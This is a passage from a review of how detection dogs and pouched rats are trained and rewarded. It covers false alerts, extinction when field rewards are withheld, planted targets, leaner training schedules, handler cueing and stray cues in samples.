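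The Angolan and Texan results are compatible. In Angola, false alerts were never rewarded, so each increase in reward made correct alerts more valuable relative to false ones. In the Texas experiment, food followed nearly two-thirds of false alerts, which made the difference in value much smaller. Rewarding unchecked alerts narrows this difference. Larger rewards for confirmed finds widen it, so trainers worried about drift don't need to keep those rewards small.

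### Paying for "nothing here"

Another way to restrain false alerts is to make passing over a clean place worth something. Suppose the handler rewards a share k of correct rejections, every correct alert and no false ones. The alerting rule then becomes

P ≥ (c + kr) / (r(1 + k))

In the worked example, rewarding 40% of correct rejections raises the threshold from 0.20 to 0.43. The dog gives false alerts at about 2.5% of clean places instead of 8%, but it finds only 52% of the targets instead of 72%. The rewards make the dog more cautious but no better at smelling. This is a poor trade-off when searching for explosives, though it might suit a unit searching for something less dangerous.

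This trade-off is why the experimenters who exercised dogs on a treadmill rewarded only some correct rejections. *A canine model to evaluate the effect of exercise intensity and duration* also shows that factors other than reward can shift a dog's criterion for alerting. The rewards stayed the same, but the three dogs leaned towards alerting when they walked and towards silence when they trotted. The experiment had no group that went unrewarded for correct rejections, so it cannot show how many false alerts those rewards prevented.

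DeChant, Bunker and Hall (2021), in *Stimulus Control of Odorant Concentration*, used rewards of this kind to teach four shelter dogs to ignore a faint version of their target. The dogs had learned to alert to isoamyl acetate, and a machine rewarded them both for finding it and for passing over clean air. Without further training, they also sometimes alerted to the same odour at a quarter of the strength. The experimenters then replaced the clean air with the quarter-strength odour and rewarded the dogs for passing it over. Within six sessions of 40 trials, the dogs were right more than 90% of the time.

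When clean air again became the thing to ignore, the dogs went back to alerting to the quarter-strength odour about as often as before. When the researchers resumed rewarding them for ignoring the quarter-strength odour, those alerts dropped again, but so did alerts to the full-strength target. The dogs gave fewer false alerts to clean air after the training, though the researchers say extra practice alone might explain this.

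They also warn that if a dog is rewarded for rejecting a supposedly clean sample that has picked up some of the target odour, it may learn to ignore real targets that smell about that strong. It would still look proficient in training because it would go on alerting to the stronger samples. Rewarding correct rejections therefore requires the trainer to be sure that the clean samples are uncontaminated.

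Giezen describes a 1993 pigeon experiment by Voss, McCarthy and Davison that compared rewarding and not rewarding correct rejections. The birds pecked a left key for a bright light and a right key for a dim one. One group got food for both correct answers. The other got food only for correct pecks on the left key, and a period of darkness after mistakes. This second group favoured the left key more, as the alerting rule would predict, but was also more accurate overall, and remained so when the experimenters made the two lights harder to tell apart.

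Animals can also reject clean samples reliably without being rewarded for it. Giezen reports a study in which two pouched rats screened sputum for tuberculosis and earned food only for correct alerts. The rats found 73% of the positive samples and passed over 93% of the negative ones. The dogs that Edwards and colleagues trained also got no reward for correct rejections, and they rejected clean samples at a high rate whether targets made up 6% or 88% of the samples. Requiring a longer nose hold had already reduced these dogs' false alerts. It may be a safer remedy than rewarding rejections, because it does not require anyone to know which places are clean.

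On a real search, nobody knows whether an all clear is correct. In their free-food paper, DeChant and colleagues propose that handlers occasionally reward all clears without checking them. They reason that few of these rewards would be mistaken, because their dogs rarely gave an all clear when a target was present. But those dogs had never earned anything extra for an all clear. Rewarding all clears gives a dog a reason to give more of them, including when it has smelled something faint.

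The alerting rule suggests that the risk is serious. If the handler rewards every correct alert and 40% of all clears, whether or not they are correct, the threshold in the worked example rises to 0.60 and the dog finds only 38% of targets. If the handler rewards all clears but follows the common advice not to reward alerts on real searches, a dog that can tell real searches from training always does better to give an all clear. DeChant and colleagues want researchers to test the idea on working dogs before anyone relies on it, since a handler in the field would never learn which targets the dog had missed.

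## Trials of withholding field rewards and of maintenance training

The simplest way to avoid rewarding false alerts is to reward no alerts on real searches. But this leads to extinction, the loss of the trained response, which researchers have measured in rats and dogs. They have also tried several ways to keep animals working without rewarding unverified alerts.

### When alerts stop paying

The organisation APOPO trains African giant pouched rats in Tanzania to scratch the ground when they smell a landmine. Nobody knows where the mines are on a real minefield, so the trainers never reward a scratch there. Mahoney, Durgin and colleagues (2012), in *Mine Detection Rats*, tested how withholding rewards affects the rats' accuracy, using APOPO's training field, where staff know the position of every mine.

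Each day, five rats took turns searching a plot of 100 square metres containing one mine. At first, the rats earned food only for scratching within a metre of the mine. They found 97.8% of the mines and made very few errors, according to a later summary in *Evaluating Landmine-detection Rats in Operational Conditions* (Mahoney, Edwards and colleagues, 2014). The researchers then stopped giving food. Every rat scratched less often, and a decline in accuracy was evident within three days on average. When the food resumed, the rats took four days on average to regain their earlier accuracy.

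False alerts did not rise significantly, and the rats had made so few to begin with that a fall would have been hard to detect. As the alerting rule predicts, the unrewarded rats missed mines rather than scratching everywhere. Withholding rewards therefore does not seem to cause drift. On a minefield, though, a missed mine is a much worse mistake than a false alert, and the trial suggests that misses begin within days of withholding rewards.

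The decline may have been so quick partly because the change was obvious to rats that had been getting food for every mine they found.

### When targets are scarce

Animals also search less when there is no target to find, even if the handler would reward a find. Aviles-Rosa, DeChant and colleagues explain in *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, I* that because food follows the target odour, finding the odour itself becomes a reward for searching. If the odour is never present, searching fades, but the link between odour and alert should stay intact.

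In an earlier experiment, Gazit and colleagues (2005) led explosives dogs along two similar paths, one with five explosives on it and one with none. Within the first session, the dogs searched the empty path less keenly, more often walking slowly instead of trotting or running. When the experimenters later hid an explosive there, the dogs had difficulty finding it, although they still worked well on the other path. Hiding one explosive on that path every fourth session did not restore their searching.

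Porritt and colleagues ran a longer trial with 21 dogs in a closed elementary school. Angle and Waggoner describe the set-up in *Vigilance of Detector Dogs in Repetitive Searches*. All the dogs first learned to find three explosives and one harmless odour, such as vanillin. They then searched the school once or twice every weekday for six and a half weeks, covering four rooms in about 20 minutes. Each search included 12 hidden items, and the handlers did not know which were targets. Up to four of the items were explosives for one group of seven dogs and the harmless target for a second group. The third group met only distractors.

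The third group searched noticeably less thoroughly after three searches. After the six and a half weeks, the researchers began hiding all four targets for every group. The dogs that had found nothing at work detected 23% of them, while the other two groups maintained their earlier detection rates. Aviles-Rosa and colleagues report that the third group needed six searches with explosives present to catch up.

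The researchers' own experiment used the 18 dogs and two rooms of the free-food study, before the dogs had received any free food. Correct alerts always earned a treat. The researchers cut the share of trials with a target from 90% to 10% in one room and left it at 90% in the other. In the low-target room the dogs found 47% of targets, against 94% in the other, and they abandoned 53% of trials. When a dog did put its nose in the port with the target, however, it alerted about 98% of the time in both rooms, so the dogs missed targets mostly because they had stopped searching. Their performance recovered in the first session after the researchers restored the targets.

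The dogs also gave more false alerts in the low-target room, on 13% of trials against 3% in the high-target room. Most of that gap arises because the low-target room had nine times as many blank trials on which a dog could alert falsely. In the high-target room, the dogs correctly gave an all clear on 82.5% of blank trials, so they gave false alerts on at most 17.5% of them. In the low-target room, they gave false alerts on about 15% of blank trials, assuming that they abandoned blank trials as often as other trials.

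Of the blank trials that the dogs finished in the low-target room, roughly a third ended in a false alert, which is less reassuring than the result for all blank trials. The dogs that kept working were therefore probably readier to alert than before, although under the alerting rule scarce targets should make them more cautious. Animals often behave more variably when rewards become scarce, and some of that variation may take the form of false alerts.

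Handlers can watch for the decline in searching. The dogs took an average of 26 seconds to first put their nose in a port in the low-target room, compared with eight seconds in the other room. Slow starts and incomplete searches best predicted a wrong answer. A stiff, raised tail was a weaker sign, and the observers agreed less about it.

### Why refresher training elsewhere can fail

The usual solution to both problems is to reward the animal somewhere else. In line with international standards for mine clearance, APOPO sets up a training site near each minefield, with inactive mines buried at known positions. Groups of rats take turns at the two sites and earn food for correct alerts only at the training site. Mahoney and colleagues expected this to work as long as the rats could not tell the sites apart and did not spend too long on the minefield. But the sites look different when machines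 have cut the vegetation or churned up the soil on the minefield before the rats arrive.

To test the effect of withholding field rewards, researchers had five rats search two plots a day. The rats received no rewards in the first plot. They searched the second within an hour of the first and were rewarded for every mine they found there. In the first phase of the trial the two plots looked the same, and four of the five rats went on finding mines in the unrewarded plot as reliably as in the rewarded one. The fifth, Malindi, worked for 48 days before missing the mines in the unrewarded plot on three consecutive days.

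One rat died, which left four for the second phase. Staff now hoed the vegetation off the plots where they would later withhold rewards, to make them resemble a minefield prepared by a brush-cutter. While the rats were rewarded in both kinds of plot, they found nearly every mine in each, so the hoeing had not hidden the smell. Once rewards stopped in the hoed plots, three of the four rats began to miss mines there, after 18, 21 and 26 days, but continued to find them in the grassy plots. The fourth rat, Bila, showed no clear decline in 40 days, though he found 87% of the mines in hoed ground and 96% in grass. False alerts did not change systematically in either phase.

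Two of the three rats recovered within a day or two once they were rewarded on the hoed plots again, and the third, Malindi, took ten days. Mahoney and colleagues conclude that rewarding rats in a place that differs substantially from the minefield does not effectively maintain their work there. However, the result comes from only four rats, and all of them had learned in the first phase that they would get no reward on the first plot of the day, which may have helped them notice the difference.

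Rewarding the rats for work in a different-looking plot still seems to have delayed the decline. The rats in the 2012 trial, which received no rewards anywhere, got worse within about three days, while these rats lasted about three weeks. This comparison between two trials is rough, but it suggests that refresher training on poorly matched ground keeps animals performing well for longer. A team could use that extra time if it knew when to bring the animals back.

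But the refresher session itself may not show when that is. During the school trial, all 21 dogs returned to their original training site for one day in week three and another in week six. Angle and Waggoner report that the three groups detected targets equally well there, up to a week before the final test. A handler judging by those days would have seen nothing wrong with the group that then found 23% of the targets at work. Those dogs still remembered the odours but had learned that the school contained none.

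### Planting something to find

Most of the remedies tested were designed to prevent misses by placing something in the working area that the handler can safely reward the animal for finding. The clearest example is the harmless odour in the school trial. The dogs that found only that odour at work later detected explosives as well as the dogs that had been finding explosives all along. Porritt and colleagues had feared that these dogs might concentrate on the harmless odour and neglect the real targets, but they saw no sign of this in six weeks of work.

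A 20-minute search in the trial could contain up to four plants, so a unit that hides one item per shift would provide much less practice. Research on rats suggests that infrequent practice may still help. In *Maintaining performance in searching dogs*, Thrailkill, Porritt and colleagues trained rats to search and then make a detection response to either of two targets. After further practice with only one target, the rats also responded more strongly to the other when the experimenters tested both without rewards. Infrequent encounters with the practised target were still effective, and the method also worked when the two targets involved different senses. These were laboratory rats responding to signals such as sounds, so the result supports the principle more than any particular number of plants per shift.

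Planting items has little direct effect on drift, but it lets a handler ignore unchecked alerts without the dog giving up, which removes one of the main reasons for rewarding them. A handler who plants items and also rewards unchecked alerts would still be rewarding mistakes. Planting takes ongoing work, because someone has to hide each item, record where it is, collect it afterwards, and tell the handler which alerts to reward without revealing the position in advance.

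#### Scented spots on minefields

Staff cannot walk into an uncleared minefield to bury practice mines, so Mahoney, Cox and colleagues (2013), in *Reinforcement for Operational Mine Detection Rats*, tried scenting the ground with TNT, the main explosive in most mines. They sealed five milligrams of it in a small plastic bag and tied the bag to a telescopic fishing rod on a metal stand. From the edge of a plot, the rod could lower the bag onto the ground up to three metres away. They later removed the bag, leaving a spot that smelled of TNT and no other trace that a rat might learn to look for.

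Six rats searched plots that contained no mines, and neither the trainers nor the people recording the results knew where the bags had lain. After a filled bag had lain on the ground for 16 hours, all six rats scratched at the spot in all 18 tests. A rat scratched where an empty bag had lain only once. No rat had scratched at either place before the bags went down, so the ground was not attracting them.

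When the bag stayed down for one hour, an average of 1.3 of the six rats found the spot. After 16 hours, the average was 5.7. The smell faded once the bag was gone, and an average of 3.7 rats found the spot after one day, three after three days and 1.3 after six days. A team would therefore have to put the bags out in the afternoon and use the spots the next morning. It would also need to record old spots, because some rats would still report them days later.

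The researchers consider the method cheap and quick. They worried mainly that rats might learn to tell the spots from real mines, which give off other odours besides TNT, and then stop reporting the mines. Mahoney, Lalonde and colleagues (2014), in *Landmine‐detection rats*, tested this with five rats under simulated working conditions, giving food for every alert to a spot but not for alerts to mines. All five rats kept finding the mines accurately, and the team began evaluating the method on minefields in Angola and Mozambique.

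The rats learned to treat hoed and grassy plots differently, so they might eventually learn to distinguish TNT spots from mines as well. The three affected rats took between 18 and 26 days to learn the difference between the plots, even though it was easy to see. A trial meant to rule out such learning for TNT spots would have to last considerably longer.

### Known positives among unknown samples

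Planting known positives is easiest when the samples are brought to the animal. *Pouched Rats' Detection of Tuberculosis in Human Sputum* (Mahoney, Weetjens and colleagues, 2012) describes how APOPO did this with its tuberculosis rats, which get food only for alerting to samples that a clinic has already found positive by microscopy. In each session a rat sniffed 70 samples through holes in a cage floor and alerted by pausing for five seconds. Seven of the samples were known positives, and the rat got no food for alerting to the other 63.

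Ten rats evaluated 910 samples in this way. Laboratory cultures and genetic tests, which are more sensitive than a microscope, found the tuberculosis bacterium in 129 samples, and the clinic had detected it in 86 of those. Trainers could therefore reward about two-thirds of the possible correct alerts, and they rewarded hardly any false ones. In the worked example, rewarding two-thirds of correct alerts raises the threshold for alerting from 0.20 to 0.30. The animal then finds 63% of targets instead of 72%, and its false alert rate falls from 8% to about 5%.

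The real rats performed well enough to be useful. On average, each rat detected 68% of the positive samples and passed over 87% of the negative ones, and all ten had been doing this work for at least a year. When the researchers counted a patient as positive if at least two of the ten rats alerted, the rats detected 66 of 81 infected patients, while the clinic detected 47. This is the best evidence that animals can keep working for a long time when most samples can never earn them a reward. However, the trial had no comparison group on a different reward schedule, so it cannot show how many detections were lost by leaving alerts unrewarded.

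It also shows that false alerts are hard to identify. Six or more rats had alerted to 60 samples that had tested negative in the laboratory. A further genetic test found tuberculosis in 18 of them, and in seven of 100 randomly chosen samples that the rats had passed over. If the trainers had relied on the laboratory results alone, they would have wrongly treated the alerts to those 18 samples as false.

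Known positives guard against both misses and drift. They require a steady supply of samples that someone else has confirmed, and a second test of whatever the animals pick out. A unit that screens parcels could mix in planted targets in much the same way, but a dog searching a building isn't given items one after another.

### Training with fewer targets

Another approach is to prepare the animal for searches with few targets. DeChant, Aviles-Rosa and colleagues tested this in *Increasing odor detection performance after training with progressively leaner schedules*, using the same 18 dogs and two rooms. Nine dogs trained with targets in 90% of trials, as before. For the other nine, the researchers lowered the share by ten percentage points whenever a dog scored at least 85% in two consecutive sessions, until the share reached 20%. All the dogs then worked in the operational room for five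 days with targets in 10% of trials.

The dogs that had trained with fewer targets got 91% of trials right, compared with 60% for the others. They also found more of the targets (98% against 71%) and abandoned fewer trials (7% against 35%). These figures exclude one dog from the low-target group that stopped working in both rooms. One dog in nine is too small a sample to estimate a failure rate, but this case suggests that training with few targets may put some animals off.

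This first experiment concerned misses, and both groups gave few false alerts in the operational room. The results were different when the researchers tested 23 certified explosives dogs from police forces and other organisations, working with their usual handlers. The dogs searched six boxes, and the handler called out the number of any box at which the dog alerted. A computer then signalled whether the answer was right, so nobody in the room knew beforehand where the target was.

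In the first test, only two of the 20 trials contained a target. The dogs abandoned few trials but gave false alerts in more than a quarter of the trials. Over the next three days, half of the dogs practised with targets in 90% of trials, while for the others the share was gradually reduced, usually to 20%. All the dogs then took three more tests, with targets in 10%, 5% and finally none of the trials. The table gives the share of all trials that ended in a false alert.

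| Training | First test | Tests after training |
|---|---|---|
| Targets stayed at 90% | 31% | 17% |
| Targets fell towards 20% | 27% | 8% |

The difference between the groups after training was statistically significant (p = .03). Among these remedies, this is the best evidence that a training schedule can reduce false alerts in working dogs. The training took only three days, with two or three short sessions a day.

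It is much less clear why the false alert rate was so high at the start. Years of unchecked rewards could have produced it, but there are simpler explanations. The dogs had warmed up on ten trials that all contained a target, so neither they nor their handlers had seen a blank trial on this equipment. The group that kept training with plentiful targets also improved, perhaps because the dogs and handlers were getting used to the boxes. The handlers also interpreted the alerts, so some of the errors may have been theirs.

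DeChant and colleagues suggest that the working dogs gave false alerts, whereas the laboratory dogs had given up, because handlers kept the working dogs searching. The working dogs were mostly on a leash, and their handlers had them sniff boxes again more than 800 times. Neither those repeat visits nor a dog's tail position predicted whether it would get a trial right. A handler may be able to keep a dog from abandoning a search by insisting, but these dogs gave no visible warning of a false alert.

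The tests after training could not show whether the more cautious dogs also missed more targets, because each dog met only three. One dog in the high-target group and two in the low-target group each missed one. The training also cannot replace finds at work, because a dog that never meets a target on the job will eventually search less, however it was trained. The researchers recommend combining the training with harmless planted targets.

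### Blank searches

Every alert on a blank search is false, so blank searches are the most direct way to measure drift. They also teach the dog that some searches end without a find. DeChant and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 38 police and other professional handlers, 95% of whom trained their dogs at least once a week. Three-quarters of the handlers ran one blank search or none in a typical session, and 13% never ran any.

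A dog that always finds something in training has had little chance to learn what to do when there is nothing to find. A textbook chapter cited in *Canine detection for biodiversity protection* (Rojas-Guevara, Prada-Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such a dog, after searching everywhere without success, may alert anyway on the chance of a reward.

The timing of false alerts is consistent with dogs alerting for reward rather than for the target, but it doesn't prove it. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* compares how long teams had searched before their first call. Among sport detection teams, those whose first call was a false alert had searched about 20 seconds longer than those whose first call was a hit. Some of this gap would appear even if no dog alerted just for the reward, because a dog that hasn't come across the target will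 naturally have searched longer. An impatient handler could also have prompted the alert. Teams that trained on blank searches more often showed no significant difference in this pattern. The professional teams made too few false alerts to compare.

How trainers respond to a false alert may matter as much as how often they run blank searches. Rojas-Guevara and colleagues trained four dogs to find trafficked wildlife for the Colombian police, and the dogs at first gave false alerts, particularly to the smell of a pig's hoof. After a false alert, the trainers let the dog sniff the real target ten more times, with praise and food each time, before returning to discrimination practice, and the errors disappeared. But following a false alert immediately with ten easy rewards could teach a dog to give more of them, so trainers who use this method would do well to leave a gap between the alert and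 the rewards.

The same study gave verified rewards in a double-blind test. Neither the handler nor the evaluator knew where the targets were, but a third person did, and told the handler whether to reward each alert. The dogs gave no false alerts in this final test. This method requires an extra person, and it puts someone who knows where the targets are close enough for the dog to watch.

### What standards ask for and what handlers do

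While NPSA tells handlers not to reward an alert to an unknown substance, American standards address dogs' reliability mainly through certification. SWGDOG, a scientific working group that wrote guidelines for detection dogs, recommended in a document on NIST's website that certification last one year. To be certified, a team normally has to alert to at least 90% of targets and stay within a limit for false alerts that depends on the type of work. According to the document, a certified team still needs regular maintenance training.

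The Standards Board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences later based its standard for explosives dogs on SWGDOG's guidelines. A subcommittee of OSAC, an organisation of forensic science committees, wrote the first draft. When a commenter asked for a single term for alerts that turn up nothing, the Board kept two, "false-alert" and "non-productive response". Presumably the first means an alert that somebody knows to be wrong, and the second an alert after which nobody finds anything. The distinction matters for rewards because only in the first case can a handler be confident that withholding the toy was right.

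A pass mark for false alerts is a useful check on drift only if the dog behaves in the test as it does at work. The dogs that found nothing in the school were still detecting targets normally at their training site, where a yearly test might well take place. Testing dogs where they work, without telling the handler, would be more informative but considerably harder to arrange.

*Range of detection and naturalistic search performance for spotted lanternfly* suggests how often handlers may reward mistakes when they can reward any alert they believe. In the first of two experiments, volunteers and their pet dogs walked along a line past hidden egg masses. About 70% of the alerts that handlers called within five metres of the line were correct. If the handlers rewarded every alert they called, as the police handler of a drug dog named Lex did, about 30% of the rewards within that distance were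 for mistakes.

Waiting for confirmation would not have solved the problem. In seven of the trials, dogs alerted at places where the experimenters had put nothing, but the researchers later found naturally occurring egg masses at all seven. An evaluator who rewarded dogs according to the map of hidden targets would have withheld rewards for seven correct alerts.

The second experiment sent dogs into woodland with an unknown number of egg masses. At one location, four dogs made 29 alerts, and people later confirmed 25 of them by eye. At the other, five dogs made seven alerts, and trained searchers could not confirm any of them, even after checking high in the trees and among fallen timber. Egg masses are hard to see, and other researchers have found that more than half are over three metres up. The dogs may have been wrong all seven times, or the searchers may have missed egg masses that the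 dogs could smell. A handler would have had to decide whether to reward each of these alerts without knowing whether it was correct.

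## Experiments on alerts that follow the handler or other stray cues

One dog learned to freeze at the sight of its handler's tennis ball rather than at the target odour, even though a real sample was nearby. If a cue like that is easier to notice than a faint odour and predicts the reward about as well, the animal has good reason to use it. According to Auburn University's *Effectiveness of Marker Training for Odor Detection Canines* (2025), careful timing of odour and reward in early training helps prevent dogs from learning such cues.

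This can cause trouble even if the animal still uses the odour. In the worked example, the dog has a sensitivity of 2, one place in ten holds a target, and the handler never rewards a false alert. Suppose the handler knows where the training samples are and unintentionally pauses at 90% of the places with a target and 10% of the clean ones. A pause is then nine times as likely at a target as at a clean place. If the pause and the smell are otherwise unrelated, a reward-maximising dog should combine them. Where the handler pauses, the dog should alert even if the smell is four times as likely at a clean place as at a target. Where the handler walks on, it should alert only if the smell is at least about 20 times as likely at a target as at a clean place.

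In training, a dog that uses its handler's pauses as well as its nose finds 89% of targets and alerts falsely at 4% of clean places, compared with 72% and 8% for a dog that uses only its nose. On a real search, however, the handler pauses on hunches. Although nobody has ever rewarded the dog for a false alert, it now alerts at 38% of the clean places where the handler pauses, and it finds only 31% of the targets where the handler does not pause.

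### Searches with nothing to find

In *Handler Beliefs Affect Scent Detection Dog Outcomes* (2011), Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer tested whether a handler's belief could affect alerts when no target was present. They recruited 18 dog teams. According to the trade publication AviationPros, 13 of the dogs were trained to detect drugs, three to detect explosives and two to detect both.

The teams searched four rooms in a church. The experimenters told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper would mark a scent in two of the rooms. No room contained a target scent. One had nothing added, one had red paper, one had a hidden decoy (sausage and a tennis ball), and one had red paper marking a hidden decoy. Each team searched every room twice, for a total of 144 searches. An observer who did not know what was in the room recorded each alert that the handler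 called.

The handlers called 225 alerts, all of them false. *False Alerts* (Erowid, 2011) reports 21 searches with no alert and 123 with at least one. One team seems never to have alerted, which would account for eight of the 21 searches without an alert. If so, the other 17 teams gave a false alert in about nine searches out of ten.

The psychology blog Mind Hacks' *Sniffing out the unconscious* (2011) quotes figures from The Economist for alerts at the spots where the experimenters had put something:

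| What was at the spot | Alerts there, out of a possible 36 |
|---|---|
| Red paper | 32 |
| Red paper and decoy | 30 |
| Decoy only | 17 |

The fourth room had no such spot. The paper clearly affected where handlers called alerts, but the average number of alerts per search did not differ between the four rooms. Searches with no alert were more common in the rooms without paper, so the teams that did alert there must have alerted more times per search.

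The table accounts for 79 of the 225 alerts. The other 146, nearly two-thirds, were at places where the experimenters had put nothing. These are hard to interpret because the handlers had reason to expect a target in every room, which left no room they believed to be empty for comparison. The handlers' expectation may have produced these alerts, but so may a general readiness to alert that the dogs had acquired earlier, including through drift. The evidence that the paper had an effect is much stronger, because handlers called an alert nearly twice as often at a spot marked with paper as at a spot with only a decoy to interest the dog.

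### Was it the dog or the handler?

The observers recorded the handlers' calls rather than the dogs' behavior, so their records can't distinguish between two possible errors. A handler who expected a scent might have slowed down and stared at the red paper, and the dog might have responded by sitting. Or the dog might have sniffed the paper in passing, and the handler might have called an alert that never happened. Handlers may also have led their dogs back to the paper more often, giving both errors more chances to occur.

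*Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011), a legal article on the study, lists ways handlers can prompt a dog, many of which Papet had observed while training and testing teams for homeland security work. These include changing the pitch of the voice, reaching for the reward too soon, circling back to a place the dog has already sniffed, tightening the leash, and standing still near a possible target.

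A handler could also misread a dog. In *Insights from the field* (2026), a study of handlers' views on training and testing, handlers said that a dog's response can be subtle or ambiguous and that they have to make judgement calls. Lit and colleagues worded their conclusion to fit both explanations, writing that handlers' beliefs strengthened "handler identification of detection dog alerts". They also noted that onlookers had tended to interpret Clever Hans's behaviour as they expected.

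The two explanations call for different remedies. If the dog is following the handler, the trainer has to change what the dog responds to. If the handler is misreading the dog, the dog may be reliable, at least at first. But giving it a toy for a passing sniff rewards a false alert, which could also cause drift over time.

Video could have helped to separate them, and Ensminger and Papet find it curious that the researchers did not film the searches. Ensminger and Papet also describe an experiment in which dogs followed human scent taken from bomb fragments and two of the dogs alerted to the wrong person. The researchers in that experiment reviewed the videotapes and concluded that the handlers had cued the dogs.

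### Objections to the church experiment

The main technical objection is that the dogs might have been alerting to a real, if faint, target odour left in the rooms. To make the deception convincing, an experimenter carried a metal box of marijuana and a canvas bag of gunpowder into each room at the start of the day and put them down briefly by the door. All the samples were in three layers of sealed plastic, but Ensminger and Papet point out that the bag held about 170 grams of gunpowder, whereas many trainers use one to ten grams.

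Lit and colleagues had replied in their paper that no dog alerted near the spot by the door, and that trainers teach dogs to find the source of an odour, not scattered traces. Ensminger and Papet were not persuaded, since dogs usually find a source by following scattered traces to it. They wanted some searches in rooms that no drugs or explosives had ever entered, which would have been an easy control to add. Without it, leftover odour could account for some of the 225 alerts, though it does not readily explain why so many were at the red paper.

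Some handlers suggested that their dogs had followed the saliva or other traces of earlier dogs. The researchers answered that this would not explain the different patterns in rooms with and without paper. That is a fair answer, but if the first few dogs alerted at the paper because of their handlers, those dogs' traces could have drawn later dogs to the same spot. The 32 alerts might then overstate the handlers' influence.

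The study's realism is also open to question. Ensminger and Papet compare it to a case where police have watched someone leave drugs in a car and then ask a handler to search it. In a more common roadside search, the officer only suspects something, so the handler's expectation of finding drugs is weaker, though they add that a handler might still be tempted to call an alert to check a hunch.

Handlers reacted angrily. In NPR's *Eliminating Police Bias When Handling Drug-Sniffing Dogs* (2017), Lit called the study "a real career-ender", and she could not get handlers to cooperate in further research. Cynthia Otto, who runs a working dog centre at the University of Pennsylvania, said people felt the researchers had duped the handlers.

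A blog post on canine scent sports, *Is your K9 Nose Work dog working you* (2014), describes a study that appeared on Roger Abrantes's website in 2012 as a reply to Lit's. The dogs in that study found the target scents whatever their handlers believed. False alerts increased with the handlers' beliefs, but the increase was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against Lit's result, because a study with too few dogs can miss a real increase.

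### Telling handlers how many targets there are

DeChant, Ford and Hall ran a related experiment without deceiving anyone. In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams searched three rooms in turn. The first two rooms each contained one target and the third contained none. The researchers told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one room was empty, and told the others only that there were three areas to search. Whenever a handler called an alert, the experimenter immediately said whether it was right.

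In the empty room, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave a false alert. Knowing the number of targets did not significantly affect the false alert rate in either group. Sport teams that had not been told the number spent 69 seconds longer in the empty room than those that had, and their dogs looked back at their handlers about three times as often. The professional teams showed little difference in either respect.

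The information may not have changed what the handlers expected. In a survey after the searches, both groups reported similar expectations of a target in the third room. Many teams had also missed a target by then, so a handler who knew there were two might reasonably have thought one was still to come. The professionals missed half of the targets in the first room and 35% in the second.

Eight sport handlers knew the number of targets and found both, so they had good reason to think that the third room was empty. Two of them still called an alert there, perhaps because their dogs gave convincing alerts without encouragement or because the handlers had lost track. With about 20 sport teams in each group, the experiment could reliably have detected only a difference in false alerts of around 40 percentage points or more.

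The marked rooms in the church did not produce more alerts in total either, although DeChant, Ford and Hall present their study as a contrast with the earlier one. The paper markers mainly affected where handlers called alerts. DeChant, Ford and Hall never told handlers where a target might be, so they could not have found an effect like that. Together, the studies suggest that a handler who suspects a particular spot affects the outcome more than one who only knows how many targets to expect, though nobody has tested that comparison directly.

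Their video recordings also show how much depends on the handler's reading of the dog. When a team missed a target, the sport dogs had sniffed at it about three seconds longer than at a similar spot nearby, and the professional dogs about nine and a half seconds longer. The dogs had probably noticed something, but either they did not alert clearly or the handlers did not recognise the alert.

Fifty-three of the teams also searched two more areas, one with the judge watching and one with the judge facing a wall, and were about equally accurate in both. The judge was a researcher who knew about unintended cueing and was trying to avoid it, so the result does not show that a colleague who knows where the targets are can safely watch a search, particularly if that colleague wants the dog to pass.

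### Cues that come with the samples

Blinding the handler does not remove a cue that is in the sample. The journal editorial *Working Dogs* describes a case that Guest and colleagues investigated after their medical detection dogs' performance suddenly dropped. They found that in training the dogs had partly relied on whether staff had dipped a test strip in the urine samples. Trainers could have checked every reward against the patient's diagnosis without noticing the problem.

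Dogs may also learn to recognise individual samples. In *Key considerations for the experimental training and evaluation of cancer odour detection dogs*, Elliker and colleagues (2014) taught two dogs to pick out urine from men with prostate cancer, using a training set of 50 cancer samples and 67 others. They then tested the dogs double-blind on samples the dogs had never smelled, a quarter of which came from men with cancer. One dog found 25% of the cancer samples and rejected 75% of the others, the score expected from picking a quarter of the samples at random. The other dog did worse.

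The researchers suggested that the dogs had memorised the smells of individual samples instead of learning what the cancer samples had in common. Poor results on new samples cannot prove this, because the dogs could have relied on some other feature of the training set. In either case, repeating the training samples would have led the trainers to overestimate how well the dogs could detect cancer.

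Even without a stray cue, a dog can learn something narrower than its trainers intended. Kokocińska-Kusiak and colleagues describe an experiment with dogs trained only on pure potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives. Of these dogs, 87% failed to alert to at least one of four explosive mixtures that contained it.

Samples can also pick up odour from the people who hide them. In an Oregon court case that Ensminger and Papet discuss, a defence expert argued that drug dogs might follow the scent of whoever placed the drugs. A witness explained that in the certification test, the people who hid the drugs wore gloves and walked through many parts of the area, so that a dog could not succeed by going to the most recently disturbed place. The handlers did not hide the drugs or know where they were.

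Concha, Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Using Sniffing Behavior to Differentiate True Negative from False Negative Responses*, tested ten dogs in the laboratory. The dogs walked round a carousel with eight containers. One held the target odour diluted in mineral oil and the other seven held plain mineral oil, so the dogs could not find the target by the smell of the oil. The researchers used new containers for each session, boiled the carousel's arms and vacuumed the room daily. A computer chose the target's position. The handler did not know the position and stayed behind a screen with a one-way mirror, and the person who had loaded the carousel left the room.

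The dogs still gave some false alerts, so handler cues cannot be the only cause. On average they sniffed a sample for 0.47 seconds before a false alert and 0.50 seconds before a correct one, compared with 0.27 seconds before correctly moving on. They may have smelled something like the target when they gave false alerts. If dogs sniff for less time when following a handler's cue, a short sniff before an alert might be a warning sign, but Concha and colleagues did not test this.

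### Removing the odour

Trainers can test for stray cues by removing the odour and leaving everything else the same. The researchers who gave some dogs free food used a machine with clicking valves, and a dog could have learned which click went with the target. When they disconnected the odours for ten trials but kept the valves working, the dogs' accuracy fell to about 10%. A dog choosing one of the three ports at random would have been right on about a third of the trials meant to contain a target, so the lower score suggests that the dogs mostly did not alert at all.

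This test has to be short. If the machine keeps rewarding the dog for choosing the port that would have held the odour, the dog may learn to use the clicks. If the machine gives no rewards, the dog will eventually stop responding.

A dog can also pass the test while relying partly on a stray cue. It might need some odour before it will alert, but need less when it hears the right click. To find this out, the trainer has to remove the cue and keep the odour. The dog in the worked example finds 89% of targets when its handler knows where they are, but would find 31% with a handler who never pauses.

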